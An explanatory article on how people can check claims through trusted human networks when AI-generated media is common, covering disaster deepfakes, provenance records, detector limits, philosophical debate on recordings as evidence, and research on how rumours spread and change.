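# Trusted human networks as a way to check information when synthetic media is common

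## What does it mean to check information through people you trust?

Checking information through people means deciding whether to believe a claim by asking who vouches for it and how they know, and giving less weight to how convincing it looks. People have long learned about distant events this way. The practice has drawn new attention since AI systems made synthetic media easy to produce. Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI made or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. A trusted human network is a set of people linked by relationships in which each person has reason to rely on what the other says and can hold them to account for it. Examples include a family and a town with its newspaper.

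In late October 2025, Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, and a video circulated that falsely showed Kingston's airport in ruins. Chan and Sobhan (2025) reported in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* that the clip was AI-generated and that it and similar videos drew millions of views. Jamaica's education minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said she kept receiving such videos in her own WhatsApp groups. Suppose one of those groups belongs to a family. An aunt in Toronto forwards the airport clip, a nephew is due to fly into Kingston on Friday, and a dozen relatives in three countries want to know whether the clip is real.

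### Three ways to check the video

People can start by searching the video itself for signs that it was generated. Chan and Sobhan advise looking for a generator's watermark in a corner, a blur where someone removed one, garbled lettering, or objects that melt into each other. Fact-checkers also use software. After floods hit Nepal in August 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) rejected a clip of water destroying a village street because it had visible glitches and an online detector rated it 97.2% likely to be AI-generated. Judging by eye is not always dependable. When the British consumer group Which? (2026) showed people a mix of real and fake videos, 70% failed to sort them all correctly.

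Better AI detectors would still miss many misleading videos because those videos involve no AI. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026), a readers' guide that followed the Nepal floods, describes a video that supposedly showed the bodies of flood victims in Assam, India. An Instagram creator had staged it without AI and uploaded it more than two weeks before the floods began. *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* (Elmas, 2025) reports that some of the Melissa clips were genuine footage of earlier storms.

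The family can also look for a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file showing how it was made and edited. The leading open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and various newsrooms support. A camera that follows the standard writes a manifest into the photograph, and later edits update that manifest or add another. This check will usually fail in a WhatsApp group because social media platforms regularly strip such data from what people post, according to *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists. One news organisation described in the report keeps the manifests intact in-house but loses them before publication because its publishing system does not support them.

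Even an intact record covers less than the family wants to know. Schellmann and colleagues distinguish authentication (is this a real photograph?) from verification (is what people say about it true?). In their example, a picture shows a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. A manifest could establish which camera took the picture, but not whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. *New York Times* reporters pursued that question by talking to experts.

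The remaining way to check is to ask who vouches for the claim and how they know. The family has a cousin who lives near the airport, and she can go and look. A head of state did much the same when an AI-generated video announcing a coup in France gathered twelve million plays on Facebook. Worried, the African leader messaged Emmanuel Macron to ask what was going on, as heise online's *Fake news about coup* recounts. The quality of the forgery doesn't affect the answer to such a question. Asking also works equally well on synthetic, staged and miscaptioned footage, which is probably why professional checkers so often begin with it. Borkotoky describes how one team checked a clip of an elephant pulling a drowning man to safety, supposedly in Nepal. The checkers first noticed that no news outlet had reported the rescue, then that the clip had been online since 9 August, well before the disaster,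 and they ran a detector last.

### What must hold before someone's word is good evidence

The cousin's reply is testimony, which covers anything a person believes because someone else said it, whether in speech, in writing or in a recording they vouch for. Five conditions must be met before the family can rely on the reply.

The speaker must be who she seems to be. The family should trust a message from the cousin's number only as much as they have reason to believe she sent it. The British campaign Friends Against Scams warns that criminals can copy a voice from a few seconds of online video.

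The person you trust must also have had access to the facts. Even a careful aunt in Toronto can't see the runway in Kingston as a cousin there can. Timing sometimes shows that a source lacked this access. EBU Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* notes that many of the fake Melissa videos appeared before or just as the hurricane was hitting Jamaica, when nobody could yet have filmed the aftermath.

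A source's honesty is a separate question from their identity and their access to what they describe. In September 2025 a journalism student in the Indian city of Lucknow used AI to add a leopard to a selfie on his balcony, then shared it on WhatsApp as evidence that the animal was prowling the neighbourhood. He was a real resident on his own balcony, so he would have passed checks of both identity and access. The forest department sent out nine teams before the authorities traced the picture back to him, according to Asia News Network's *‘Tiger Tiger, burning bright’*.

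People can distort an honest statement when they repeat it, so whoever passes it on has to quote it accurately. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking group, traced one viral clip to a user of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, who had labelled it as AI-generated from the start. Elmas found that a Melissa clip also began with an AI label, on TikTok, before accounts in Australia and New Zealand shared it on Facebook as real. In both cases, the people who copied the clip introduced the error.

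Last, the speaker should have learned the information independently of others who report it. If three relatives say the airport is in ruins, but all got this from the same forwarded clip, the family has one source, and counting them as three separate witnesses is false corroboration.

Identity, access, honesty and accurate quotation all concern a single speaker, and if any of them fails, her word can't serve as evidence, though a liar can still happen to repeat something true. If each of the four holds nine times in ten, regardless of the others, all four hold together only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Independence is different because a witness who copied another may well be right, but her word adds no evidence beyond what the first witness gave.

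Knowing someone well helps much more with some of these conditions than with others. If you have known your cousin for years, you have good evidence about her honesty and can more easily notice an impostor. You have weaker evidence that she was in a position to see the runway this morning, and almost no protection if she is repeating something a neighbour got wrong.

### Four kinds of network

The most familiar ties are strong ties, which are close and repeated relationships such as family or friendship. A weak tie is an acquaintance. Weak ties matter here because they reach places that a family does not. For example, relatives with no cousin in Kingston may still know a former colleague there. Social correction is when one user or group member tells another that something they shared is false, as when someone in the group replies that the airport video is fake.

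People who check a claim through local news rely on reporters whose job is to find out whether it is true. Schellmann and colleagues list what keeps newsrooms careful: training, editors, rules such as requiring two sources, published corrections and the threat of legal liability. They add that haste, thin staffing and deference to powerful sources can weaken all of these safeguards.

A trusted intermediary, such as a doctor, pastor or health worker, is a person or organization whose standing in a community lets them bring information into it. Intermediaries often have no first-hand access to the facts they pass on, but their standing makes other people's findings more credible.

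Crowd rating systems don't require people to know each other. The best known is Community Notes, on the platform X, where users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. X shows a note publicly when users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Users added a note to one copy of a Melissa video of sharks in a hotel pool, telling viewers that AI had made both the footage and the voice. Readers don't know who wrote the note, so they have to trust the procedure. This stretches the idea of a trusted network, but people still judge the claims.

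Reach and speed vary a great deal within each kind, so the table gives only rough orders of magnitude.

| Network | People one check reaches | Speed | What holds the checker to account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ties | A few to a few dozen | Minutes to hours | The relationship, and memories of past mistakes | Honest people who lack access to the facts |
| Local news | A town or county | Hours to days | Bylines, editors, corrections, libel law | Too few reporters and too little money |
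| Trusted intermediaries | Dozens to thousands | Days to weeks, often the next visit or service | Professional standing and the community's regard | Standing that outruns expertise |
| Crowd rating systems | Up to millions | Hours to days | Ratings by other users; nobody answers in person | Organised groups can misuse the ratings |

### How common synthetic media is

Political advertising in the United States is one of the few areas where anyone has counted the use of synthetic media. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites the journalism institute Poynter in putting that spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, backed by about $20 million. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*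 (2026) raised the count to 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the group's count had reached 220 videos and $137 million by 11 October, and that more than 70% of the videos did not disclose their use of AI.

No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. The Wesleyan Media Project finds ads that use AI by following news coverage, searching for disclaimers and having coders watch for AI visuals. It can count only what somebody admitted or noticed, and it describes its totals as an undercount. Since a disclaimer makes an ad easier to find, the true share without one is probably higher than 70%. The dollar figures, however, can overstate the amount of deception, because they measure spending on promotion and many of the ads deceive nobody. Rogelberg mentions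 AI footage that merely replaces a stock shot of a handshake. The same article also describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue that Talarico never gave.

Figures from elsewhere are less complete. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, checked 39 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up from seven in 2024. Political parties, politicians or media outlets had spread ten of the 39 as real. Hany Farid, a leading specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). This is one expert's estimate, and "fake" includes more than AI output. Borkotoky reports that most of the fabrications fact-checkers dealt with after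 the Nepal floods were not AI-generated.

Fakes also make people doubt genuine footage. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* describes how some viewers questioned a real video from the US Air Force's Hurricane Hunters, who fly into storms. A family that judges information by how it looks can therefore reject true information as well as accept false information.

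### The proposal that trust networks should do more of the work

In *Trust Networks as Antidote to AI Slop*, Pawel Brodzinski, who writes about product development, argues that people can no longer assume that a résumé, a business offer or an article is genuine, and that they will rely on who sent it instead. Nobody knows enough people to rely on direct acquaintance alone, so trust has to pass along a chain. If Brodzinski trusts Jose and Jose trusts Martin, Brodzinski extends trust to Martin, and later to the people Martin trusts. Trust grows in links that prove reliable, which lead to further connections, and fades in links that fail.

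Others would give human checking a larger role but depend on it less. Schellmann and colleagues observe that current tools are better at checking whether an image is authentic than whether the person presenting it is who they claim to be. They want newsrooms to pool verification work, much as wire services once pooled reporting. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) treats provenance records, platform rules, redesigned institutional procedures and public resilience as complements that cannot replace one another. Some platforms have gone further and adopted crowd checking after cutting ties with professional fact-checkers.

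Brodzinski's chain is most persuasive for introductions and hiring, where the main question is whether a person is real and decent. Factual claims are harder to check this way, as the essay's opening story shows. During an outage at Amazon Web Services, Elon Musk shared what looked like a screenshot of a CNBC headline about how much AI-generated code the company was deploying. It reached Brodzinski through at least two colleagues. They were who they appeared to be and shared it in good faith, but they had no access to the facts beyond the picture itself. Brodzinski looked up the CNBC article and found that it had a different headline and was about something else.

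## Do deepfakes make the word of known people more valuable?

Brodzinski could settle the question of the CNBC headline by comparing the screenshot with the original article. When people disagree about an event, the nearest thing to an original is usually a recording. Deepfakes make recordings easier to fabricate and easier to deny, so people may rely more on the word of those they know. But *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, by the philosopher Regina Rini (2020), argues that recordings help keep people honest in what they report. If she is right, deepfakes also remove one of the checks on the testimony people would be relying on.

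### Rini's argument

People accept most of what others tell them without checking. Rini thinks this is reasonable because speakers generally follow two norms: they mean what they say, and they know what they are talking about. Anyone who keeps breaking these norms gets a reputation as a liar or a fool, and fear of that gives even people with little good will a reason to follow them.

Her next premise is that recordings back up this system. Sometimes a recording exposes a false statement after the fact, which she calls acute correction. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial publicly. He then handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and resigned within weeks.

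Rini thinks deterrence matters more. Speakers know someone may have recorded the event they are describing, so they take more care over what they say, which she calls passive regulation. After Donald Trump fired James Comey as FBI director in 2017, Comey alleged retaliation. Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers counted this in Comey's favour. Rini adds that Comey surely knew about Nixon's tapes, which gave him a strong reason to tell the truth.

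Rini borrows from the philosophy of photography to explain why a recording should count for more than a witness. Someone who looks at a painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty, much as a listener depends on a speaker's, whereas a photograph gives the viewer something closer to seeing the thing for themselves. In Berlin, Rini saw a painting of a ruined Sicilian temple she had once visited, and something about it seemed wrong. A photograph showed that the painter had used a viewing angle that does not exist.

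Rini worries more that deepfakes will make people stop believing recordings at all than that people will believe fake ones. She imagines a series of "backstop crises", in which a damaging tape comes out, the person on it says that a machine made it, and experts argue for weeks without a clear result. After enough of these, people treat a recording as one more piece of testimony, only as good as the reputation of whoever produced it. Recordings can no longer correct false statements or deter people from making them, so speakers take less care and listeners have less reason to trust them, especially if the speakers are strangers. Rini calls these consequences speculative and accepts that they may apply only to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

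People have known for decades that photographs can be altered, and testimony did not collapse. Rini answers this objection by arguing that video was there to back up the photographs. She also expects that asking for a second recording, a test that used to work, will stop working because of deepfakes. In 2016 Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm, and the campaign said that nobody present had captured it on camera. Reporters then found two videos shot from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could easily have faked two matching videos at short notice.

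### What this means for the cousin in Kingston

Suppose Rini is right. The family can learn less from strangers' clips of the airport, so they need their cousin more. But the cousin also has less to fear if she lies, because she can dismiss any footage that contradicts her as fake. She still has a reason to tell the truth because she will go on being their cousin. Relatives compare notes and remember who misled them, and this never depended much on cameras. A stranger who posts about the airport doesn't have that reason to be truthful.

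Deepfakes make the word of known people more valuable mostly by making the alternatives less valuable. A known person, such as a cousin, is no more reliable than she was before deepfakes existed.

If people trust a recording only as much as they trust the person who made it, those who were already seldom believed lose the most. Rini notes that reliable video has sometimes let marginalised people confront a public that refused to believe them, as with phone footage of police brutality against Black people in the United States.

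### How much a video tells you

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, raised a similar worry without relying on claims about the norms of testimony. He used the philosopher Brian Skyrms's definition of information, in which a signal carries information about an event when the signal is more likely to appear if the event happened than if it did not. For a video V and an event E, this means P(V | E) > P(V | not E).

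*Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, explains that information in this sense comes in degrees. It repeats Fallis's comparison with the coral snake, whose stripes indicate that it is venomous. As harmless snakes with the same stripes become more common, the stripes carry less information.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the family thinks there is a 10% chance that the airport is in ruins, and that if it is, a convincing video of the ruins has a 90% chance of reaching them. Before AI, the chance of such a video reaching them if the airport was intact might have been 1%, so a family that saw one should have been about 91% confident that the airport was in ruins. If generators raise the 1% to 30%, the same video should leave them only 25% confident, even if it is genuine.

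The family's doubt in this case is rational. Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, uses Fallis's point to separate three harms. Deepfakes can cause false beliefs, make people unwilling to believe genuine footage, and weaken the justification of people who still believe it.

Critics have questioned how large the loss would be. Cavedon-Taylor's survey describes a reply by Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga, who argue that fakery limits itself because, if fakes were everywhere, people would ignore video and fakers would gain nothing. They also assume that fakes are costly to produce, which is much less true now than when they wrote in 2022. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, objects that a fake does no damage to people it never reaches or whose interests it doesn't affect. For example, deepfakes of a minor Moldovan television actor, however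 many there were, would not affect what most people know.

Another problem with the 30% in the example is that it lumps all videos together. The figure for a video that a broadcaster's own crew shot in Kingston could still be well under 1%.

### Recordings have always needed people behind them

The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris bases his answer to the sceptics on this difference between sources. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, he accepts that nothing inside a video guarantees its accuracy. He compares the viewer to Descartes, who looked outside his own perceptions for something to guarantee them and settled on God. Viewers have to rely instead on trusted sources, such as a reputable news organisation. According to the survey, Harris concedes in earlier work that deepfakes may threaten the value of "bare" footage and make it harder for news organisations to decide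 what they can responsibly broadcast.

The same mechanism can mislead people. Harris's *Video on demand* (2021) points out that people may find even weak video evidence compelling if it comes from a source they trust. Harris's later essay adds that people who trust the source may overlook obvious signs of manipulation.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings have never let people see for themselves. He says that anyone who learns from a photograph relies on the people who design cameras and who take, edit and publish pictures, and on the norms they enforce on one another. People have faked photographs almost since photography began. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who had published multiple exposures as real photographs of spirits, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, Eugène Appert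 pasted the heads of Paris Communards onto pictures of actors to depict atrocities, and the prints sold widely.

American newspapers routinely altered pictures in the 1880s and 1890s. Habgood-Coote, drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, describes how press photographers later built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult. On this view, deepfakes make recordings less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence, and the remedy would again be largely social.

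The history makes it hard to maintain that recordings were ever evidence independent of people. It weakens Rini's claim about deterrence less, because a liar could worry about being recorded without having any theory of photography. Professional norms also work best on people who could lose their careers, and many synthetic clips come from anonymous accounts. Habgood-Coote makes another suggestion in a footnote that matters more for human networks. Perhaps people never needed a special class of evidence to support testimony, because they can check different people's testimony against each other. The family would be doing this if they asked both the cousin and a former colleague in Kingston.

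Sorell objects that recordings matter for disputed testimony, as in court cases and journalistic exposés, but have little effect on ordinary talk. He imagines Adam, who leaves a voicemail from a bar saying he is hard at work. Adam knows he is being recorded and lies anyway, because the casual acquaintance he is calling is unlikely to hold it against him. If the police stop Adam on his drive home, footage from the car park may push him towards honesty, but mainly because the police can investigate and punish him. Sorell allows that public figures do watch what they say.

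He also doubts that even a genuine recording can still settle a political dispute. Nixon's tape was decisive partly because most Americans followed a few news sources that largely agreed on the facts. Millions of people watched the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 live on television, and many still deny or explain away what happened.

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, leaves the question of what role recordings play to these critics and disputes the prediction of political chaos. He contrasts the well-documented harm that deepfakes have done to individuals, mainly women, with the absence of evidence that they have swung elections. His explanation is that voters already discount so much political information that one more kind of falsehood makes little difference. He also set out to explain why so few political deepfakes were circulating, but that part of the puzzle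 has since disappeared, because campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. The spending doesn't show whether the ads changed votes.

Rini's premise about acute correction withstands these replies, although a recording is less effective as a correction when its audience is divided. Her premise about deterrence withstands them only for public figures and people who expect a dispute. It seems too strong to claim that recordings keep testimony honest in general, or that watching a recording was once close to seeing the event yourself. The remaining premise, that people can no longer reliably tell which recordings are real, is empirical.

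### Can people or software still tell?

In 2020, Rini thought deepfakes were not yet entirely convincing, but people already had trouble detecting some of them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a scoping review, cites work by Köbis and colleagues in which participants did no better than chance at distinguishing deepfake videos from real ones and overestimated their own ability. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for faces made with an older type of generator. Viewers performed near chance and sometimes judged the synthetic faces more trustworthy than the real ones. Newer generators are unlikely to have made detection easier.

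People have been better at spotting deepfakes when they could use what they knew about the person on screen. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a convincing deepfake of Vladimir Putin. The leading detector estimated an 8% chance that the video was artificial, while participants estimated 70%. The researchers thought this was partly because participants considered whether Putin would really act and speak that way. The experiment is old, but better image quality would not make an implausible speech more plausible. Families have the same kind of knowledge about their own members, but it would not help them judge a video of an unfamiliar place, such as a runway.

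Detectors have improved a great deal on standard tests. Jia and colleagues list one from 2026, CoDA, that averages between 95.9% and 98.2% accuracy on three common image benchmarks. Its accuracy falls to 91.0% on images from generators outside its training data and to 77.7% on unfamiliar subject matter.

Detectors often do much worse on images that have been re-digitised, for example by photographing them on a screen. In another comparison in the same review, one detector scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on re-digitised images. A second fell from 79.4% to 1.4%, although a third, which analyses texture, still scored 79.5%. This matters for family groups because people often forward screenshots of screenshots.

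Even an accurate detector can produce many false warnings when most of what it checks is real, as Harris argues in his 2024 paper. Suppose a platform scans a million videos, of which 10,000 are deepfakes. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine videos will flag 9,000 fakes and 9,900 real videos, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong. Labels can also mislead people about the fakes that the detector misses. Harris cites research on the "implied truth effect", in which people find unlabelled misinformation more accurate once they know that other items carry labels.

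### Where provenance records break

A signed provenance record avoids the guesswork of detection, provided it reaches the person who needs it. Jia and colleagues define durability as the probability that an initially recoverable signal can still be recovered after the edits and uploads a file typically goes through before someone views it. Schellmann and colleagues found that social media platforms regularly strip provenance data, so this probability is often low for a clip forwarded through them.

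Low durability also makes a missing record less informative to the family. If nearly all genuine clips lose their records on the way, a genuine clip is almost as likely as a fake to arrive without one, so a missing record carries almost no information by Fallis's measure.

Even an intact provenance record can't show that the pictured event took place. Jia and colleagues note that a signed history can leave out the disputed step, and that an attacker may remove or forge records. Anyone reading the record also has to decide which issuers to trust, so a provenance system still depends on people's judgements about one another.

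### The liar's dividend

When the public knows recordings can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one as a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend." People can also make such accusations sincerely. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months, and some opponents said it was a deepfake. Rini reports that the video was probably genuine and that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

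Experiments give some idea of how much doubt there is to exploit. Sorell describes a 2020 study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, in which 2,005 people watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump and were then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. Among people who saw a version with no explanation, about 15% or 16% said yes, while 35% to 37% said they didn't know. More than twice as many were therefore unsure as were deceived. Among those who saw a longer version that revealed it was fake, 27.5% didn't know. But some people might have been unsure without seeing any clip, and doubt about a fake doesn't show that people would also doubt something real.

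John Ternovski and P.M. Aronow came closer to measuring the dividend by warning people about deepfakes and then showing them a political video. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Waiting for deepfakes*, the warned viewers decided the video was fake rather than looking more carefully. Harris cites an earlier version of this research as evidence that warnings also reduce belief in genuine video.

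Most footage is still real, so people who become more suspicious of all footage will mostly reject genuine clips. If 95 of every 100 clips a person sees are genuine, and a warning leads them to reject an extra fifth of all clips, they will reject 19 more genuine clips to avoid one more fake.

Denying a recording doesn't always work. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment and released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon had to resign. The recording was probably more convincing because it came with a witness who had been in the room.

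## When do rumours become more accurate as they spread?

Fukuda's accuser had been in the room herself, but most people who pass on news are repeating what someone told them. A rumour is a report that circulates without secure evidence, though it may still turn out to be true, as Bordia and DiFonzo (2013) point out in *Rumors during organizational change*. A network of honest people can work as a checking system if retelling corrects rumours, but it will mislead its members if retelling garbles them. Researchers published evidence of both effects in 1947.

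### Rumours in the laboratory and in the field

To study rumour, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had one person describe a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. The accounts grew shorter (levelling), kept a few selected details (sharpening), and drifted towards what the tellers already expected (assimilation). Later researchers who repeated the experiments got much the same results, according to *Rumor*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani.

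Theodore Caplow studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. Soldiers tried to check what they heard and dropped details that officials denied. They also stopped relying on men who had proved unreliable. Errors introduced along the way tended to involve numbers.

In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour at a girls' school by hinting to several pupils that someone had stolen examination papers. Pupils who then saw a girl taken out of class without explanation passed the rumour on at nearly twice the rate of the others. The pupils also came up with new rumours, especially when the matter was important to them, but the researchers found no distortion of the planted one.

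This result is weaker than Caplow's finding that people can correct a rumour. The girls faithfully repeated a story that the researchers had made up, so the experiment shows only that people can preserve one.

Workplace rumours are also often accurate. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* puts their accuracy at 95%, citing research by Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on what employees and public relations staff recalled, and people may forget rumours that turned out to be false. But *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020) cites several older studies in which soldiers' or co-workers' rumours about their working lives were nearly always true.

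### What the laboratory chain left out

In a laboratory chain, each person hears the story once, from one other person, and has no use for the information. Caplow's soldiers heard a rumour repeatedly as it went round the regiment, and their safety could depend on it. *Rumors*, an encyclopedia entry by DiFonzo, adds that soldiers in one wartime study could ask a superior officer whether a rumour was false. The same entry describes an experiment in which chains were more accurate when each teller and listener could discuss the story. At least some of the distortion that Allport and Postman observed therefore probably came from the ban on questions.

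*Dispersed Collectivities* (Flynn, 2021) describes how the sociologist H. Taylor Buckner explained the conflicting results by the attitude people take to a rumour. People with a "critical set" know something about the subject and can strip out what is false. People with an "uncritical set" believe the rumour and pass it on, either because it meets a need or because they have nothing to judge it by, as often happens in a crisis. They may also change it to fit what they already believe. People with a "transmission set" don't care about the content and only want to pass it along. This last attitude is rare outside laboratories, but chain experiments encourage it.

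Buckner also distinguished chains from networks, in which people hear a rumour from several others. Networks are common in close groups such as small towns, army units and school cliques. If his account is right, a network should amplify the effect of its members' existing attitude. Each time they hear the rumour again, critical members get another chance to remove an error, while uncritical members find the error more believable. A close group can therefore pass on a rumour much more or much less accurately than a chain of strangers.

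Even critical discussion may make a rumour more convincing without making it more accurate. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, studied crime legends in internet newsgroups and found that people who tried to debunk a story unintentionally helped believers to refine it and relaunch a version that was harder to attack. Shibutani cites a similar observation from 1928, that rumours become more plausible as they develop because people challenge the details that don't fit. Removing implausible details makes a story more accurate only if somebody in the group has access to the facts.

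### Four conditions for accuracy

One condition is that some members of the network know the subject. In the spring of 1954, drivers in Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their windshields, and within a week people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding them too. Many feared that fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was the cause. Spiro and Starbird (2023) explain in *Rumors Have Rules* that drivers were seeing damage they had previously overlooked. Drivers checked the rumour by looking at their own windshields, and the pits seemed to confirm it because few drivers knew how pitted an ordinary windshield was. The rumour faded after scientists and local authorities refuted the main theories.

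People also need to be able to reach the source. Altay and colleagues give the example of a worker who says that John told him Mary was going to be sacked. His co-workers can judge whether John would know, and they can ask him. The history of rumour research shows that being able to reach the source helps only if someone checks it. Many writers have cited Allport and Postman's work as proof that racial stereotypes can cause eyewitnesses to make dramatic errors. Treadway and McCloskey (1989), in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance*, found that this claim was based on inaccurate accounts of the study, which anyone could have corrected by reading the original.

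For a rumour to become more accurate, speakers must also face consequences for being wrong. Caplow's soldiers lost their audience if their news was wrong, and John will have to face Mary if he misinforms her. In some groups, people face consequences for disagreeing instead. DiFonzo describes a study of prison inmates who circulated rumours about who was informing on the others until they reached a consensus, and then demanded that everyone accept it. Living at close quarters did little to make the rumours accurate, because doubting them was risky.

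Finally, people must have time to check a rumour before they act on it. An office rumour about redundancies may circulate for weeks, long enough for someone to ask a manager or see a document.

These conditions help only if people want the facts. Bordia and DiFonzo argue that people also spread rumours to please their listeners or to feel better about themselves, and that such rumours are less likely to be accurate. They surveyed employees four times in a company division that was cutting half its staff. Employees who trusted management tended to pass on rumours when they were anxious or uncertain, which suggests that they were trying to find out what was going on. Employees who distrusted management passed them on regardless, and their comments suggested that many wanted revenge.

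A speaker's wording can hint at why they are sharing a rumour. According to Bordia and DiFonzo, people looking for facts more often admit they aren't sure, or ask whether anyone else has heard the same thing. People with other motives may present the rumour as fact.

### Why disaster rumours go wrong

Altay and colleagues note in their review that rumours after natural disasters and during ethnic violence have often been highly inaccurate. German troops who invaded Belgium in the First World War also came to believe false rumours that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder them and that church towers held machine guns. Shibutani explains that the troops had expected no resistance and made sense of the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics by recalling the French irregulars of 1870. Unlike Caplow's soldiers, they had little chance of getting a reliable answer from the people the rumours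 were about.

Shibutani blames inaccurate rumours on intense excitement, which he thinks weakens people's critical ability. Disasters also remove several of the conditions for accuracy, so rumours could become inaccurate even if everyone stayed calm. In 1955, a week after severe floods, residents fled Port Jervis, New York, because of a rumour that a dam was about to break. Most people turned first to friends and relatives, but some broadcast the warning to anyone within range. Many who heard it would not have known whether the speaker was usually right, and they had no time to find out.

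People may also act on a warning they think is probably false. Suppose a family hears a rumour that a dam is breaking, and staying would be 100 times as bad as leaving if the rumour were true. The family should leave if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the rumour is true. This is sensible for each family, but it means doubt no longer stops a rumour from spreading. DiFonzo reports that after a 1934 earthquake in India, people acted on rumours they did not believe.

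In ethnic conflict, the people best placed to correct a rumour often belong to the group it accuses. Bordia and DiFonzo observe that rumours hostile to outsiders tend to circulate within close-knit groups and rarely pass between them. Members come to believe the accusation more as they hear it repeatedly from people they trust, while the accused may never hear it.

### How retelling hides the source

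In March 2020 a false warning spread across the United States that the president was about to order a two-week national quarantine. The sender claimed to have just spoken to military friends in Washington. The message followed an old pattern in which the speaker credits a well-placed person known to a friend. In Orléans in 1969, for example, people attributed a false rumour about Jewish shopkeepers to a friend's father in the police.

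Altay and colleagues ran four studies of this pattern, with 1,824 participants in total. In the first, 501 people from the United States, Britain and Ireland imagined meeting a friend who told them about a local danger, such as an escaped bear or a serial killer. The researchers varied the source the friend named, then asked participants how sure they were that the story was true, from 1 (not sure at all) to 7 (completely sure).

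| Source the friend gives for the bear story | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The friend's own father, who works at the zoo | 4.49 |
| A friend whose father works at the zoo | 4.11 |
| A friend | 3.43 |
| A friend of a friend, whose father works at the zoo | 3.33 |
| A friend of a friend | 3.28 |

The researchers call the source in the second row a "credible friend of a friend" because the zookeeper is two steps from the speaker. Naming him made the story more believable than crediting an ordinary friend, but adding one more link removed the advantage. The difference between the top two rows was small enough to be due to chance.

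The effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the study with 299 people. The credible friend of a friend scored 3.68 and the plain friend 3.30, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two studies combined showed a significant advantage for the credible friend of a friend, so the effect is probably real but modest.

In the next two studies, participants read a rumour, typed a warning to their best friend, and then answered when the friend asked how they knew. An accurate answer would have added the person who had just told them to the chain of sources. Many participants instead dropped links from the chain, a practice called source shortening, which makes the original source seem closer than it is.

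Suppose a policeman's son tells Anna about a serial killer, and Anna tells Ben that she heard it from a friend whose father is a policeman. Ben should tell Carla that the story came from a friend of a friend. If he repeats Anna's words unchanged, the policeman seems one step closer than he is. If Carla and everyone after her do the same, the policeman will still seem only two steps away after ten retellings.

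In the third study, 694 people's retellings fell into two main patterns. Most people who mentioned a well-placed source put that source two steps away (163 of 232), while most who mentioned no such source credited just one person, such as "a friend" (342 of 462). People left out the well-placed source in 36.5% of the retellings where they had received one, and invented one in only 3.1% of the others. One participant read that a friend of a friend had warned of contaminated milk, but wrote that a friend of a friend had caught *E. coli*, turning the person who passed on the warning into the victim.

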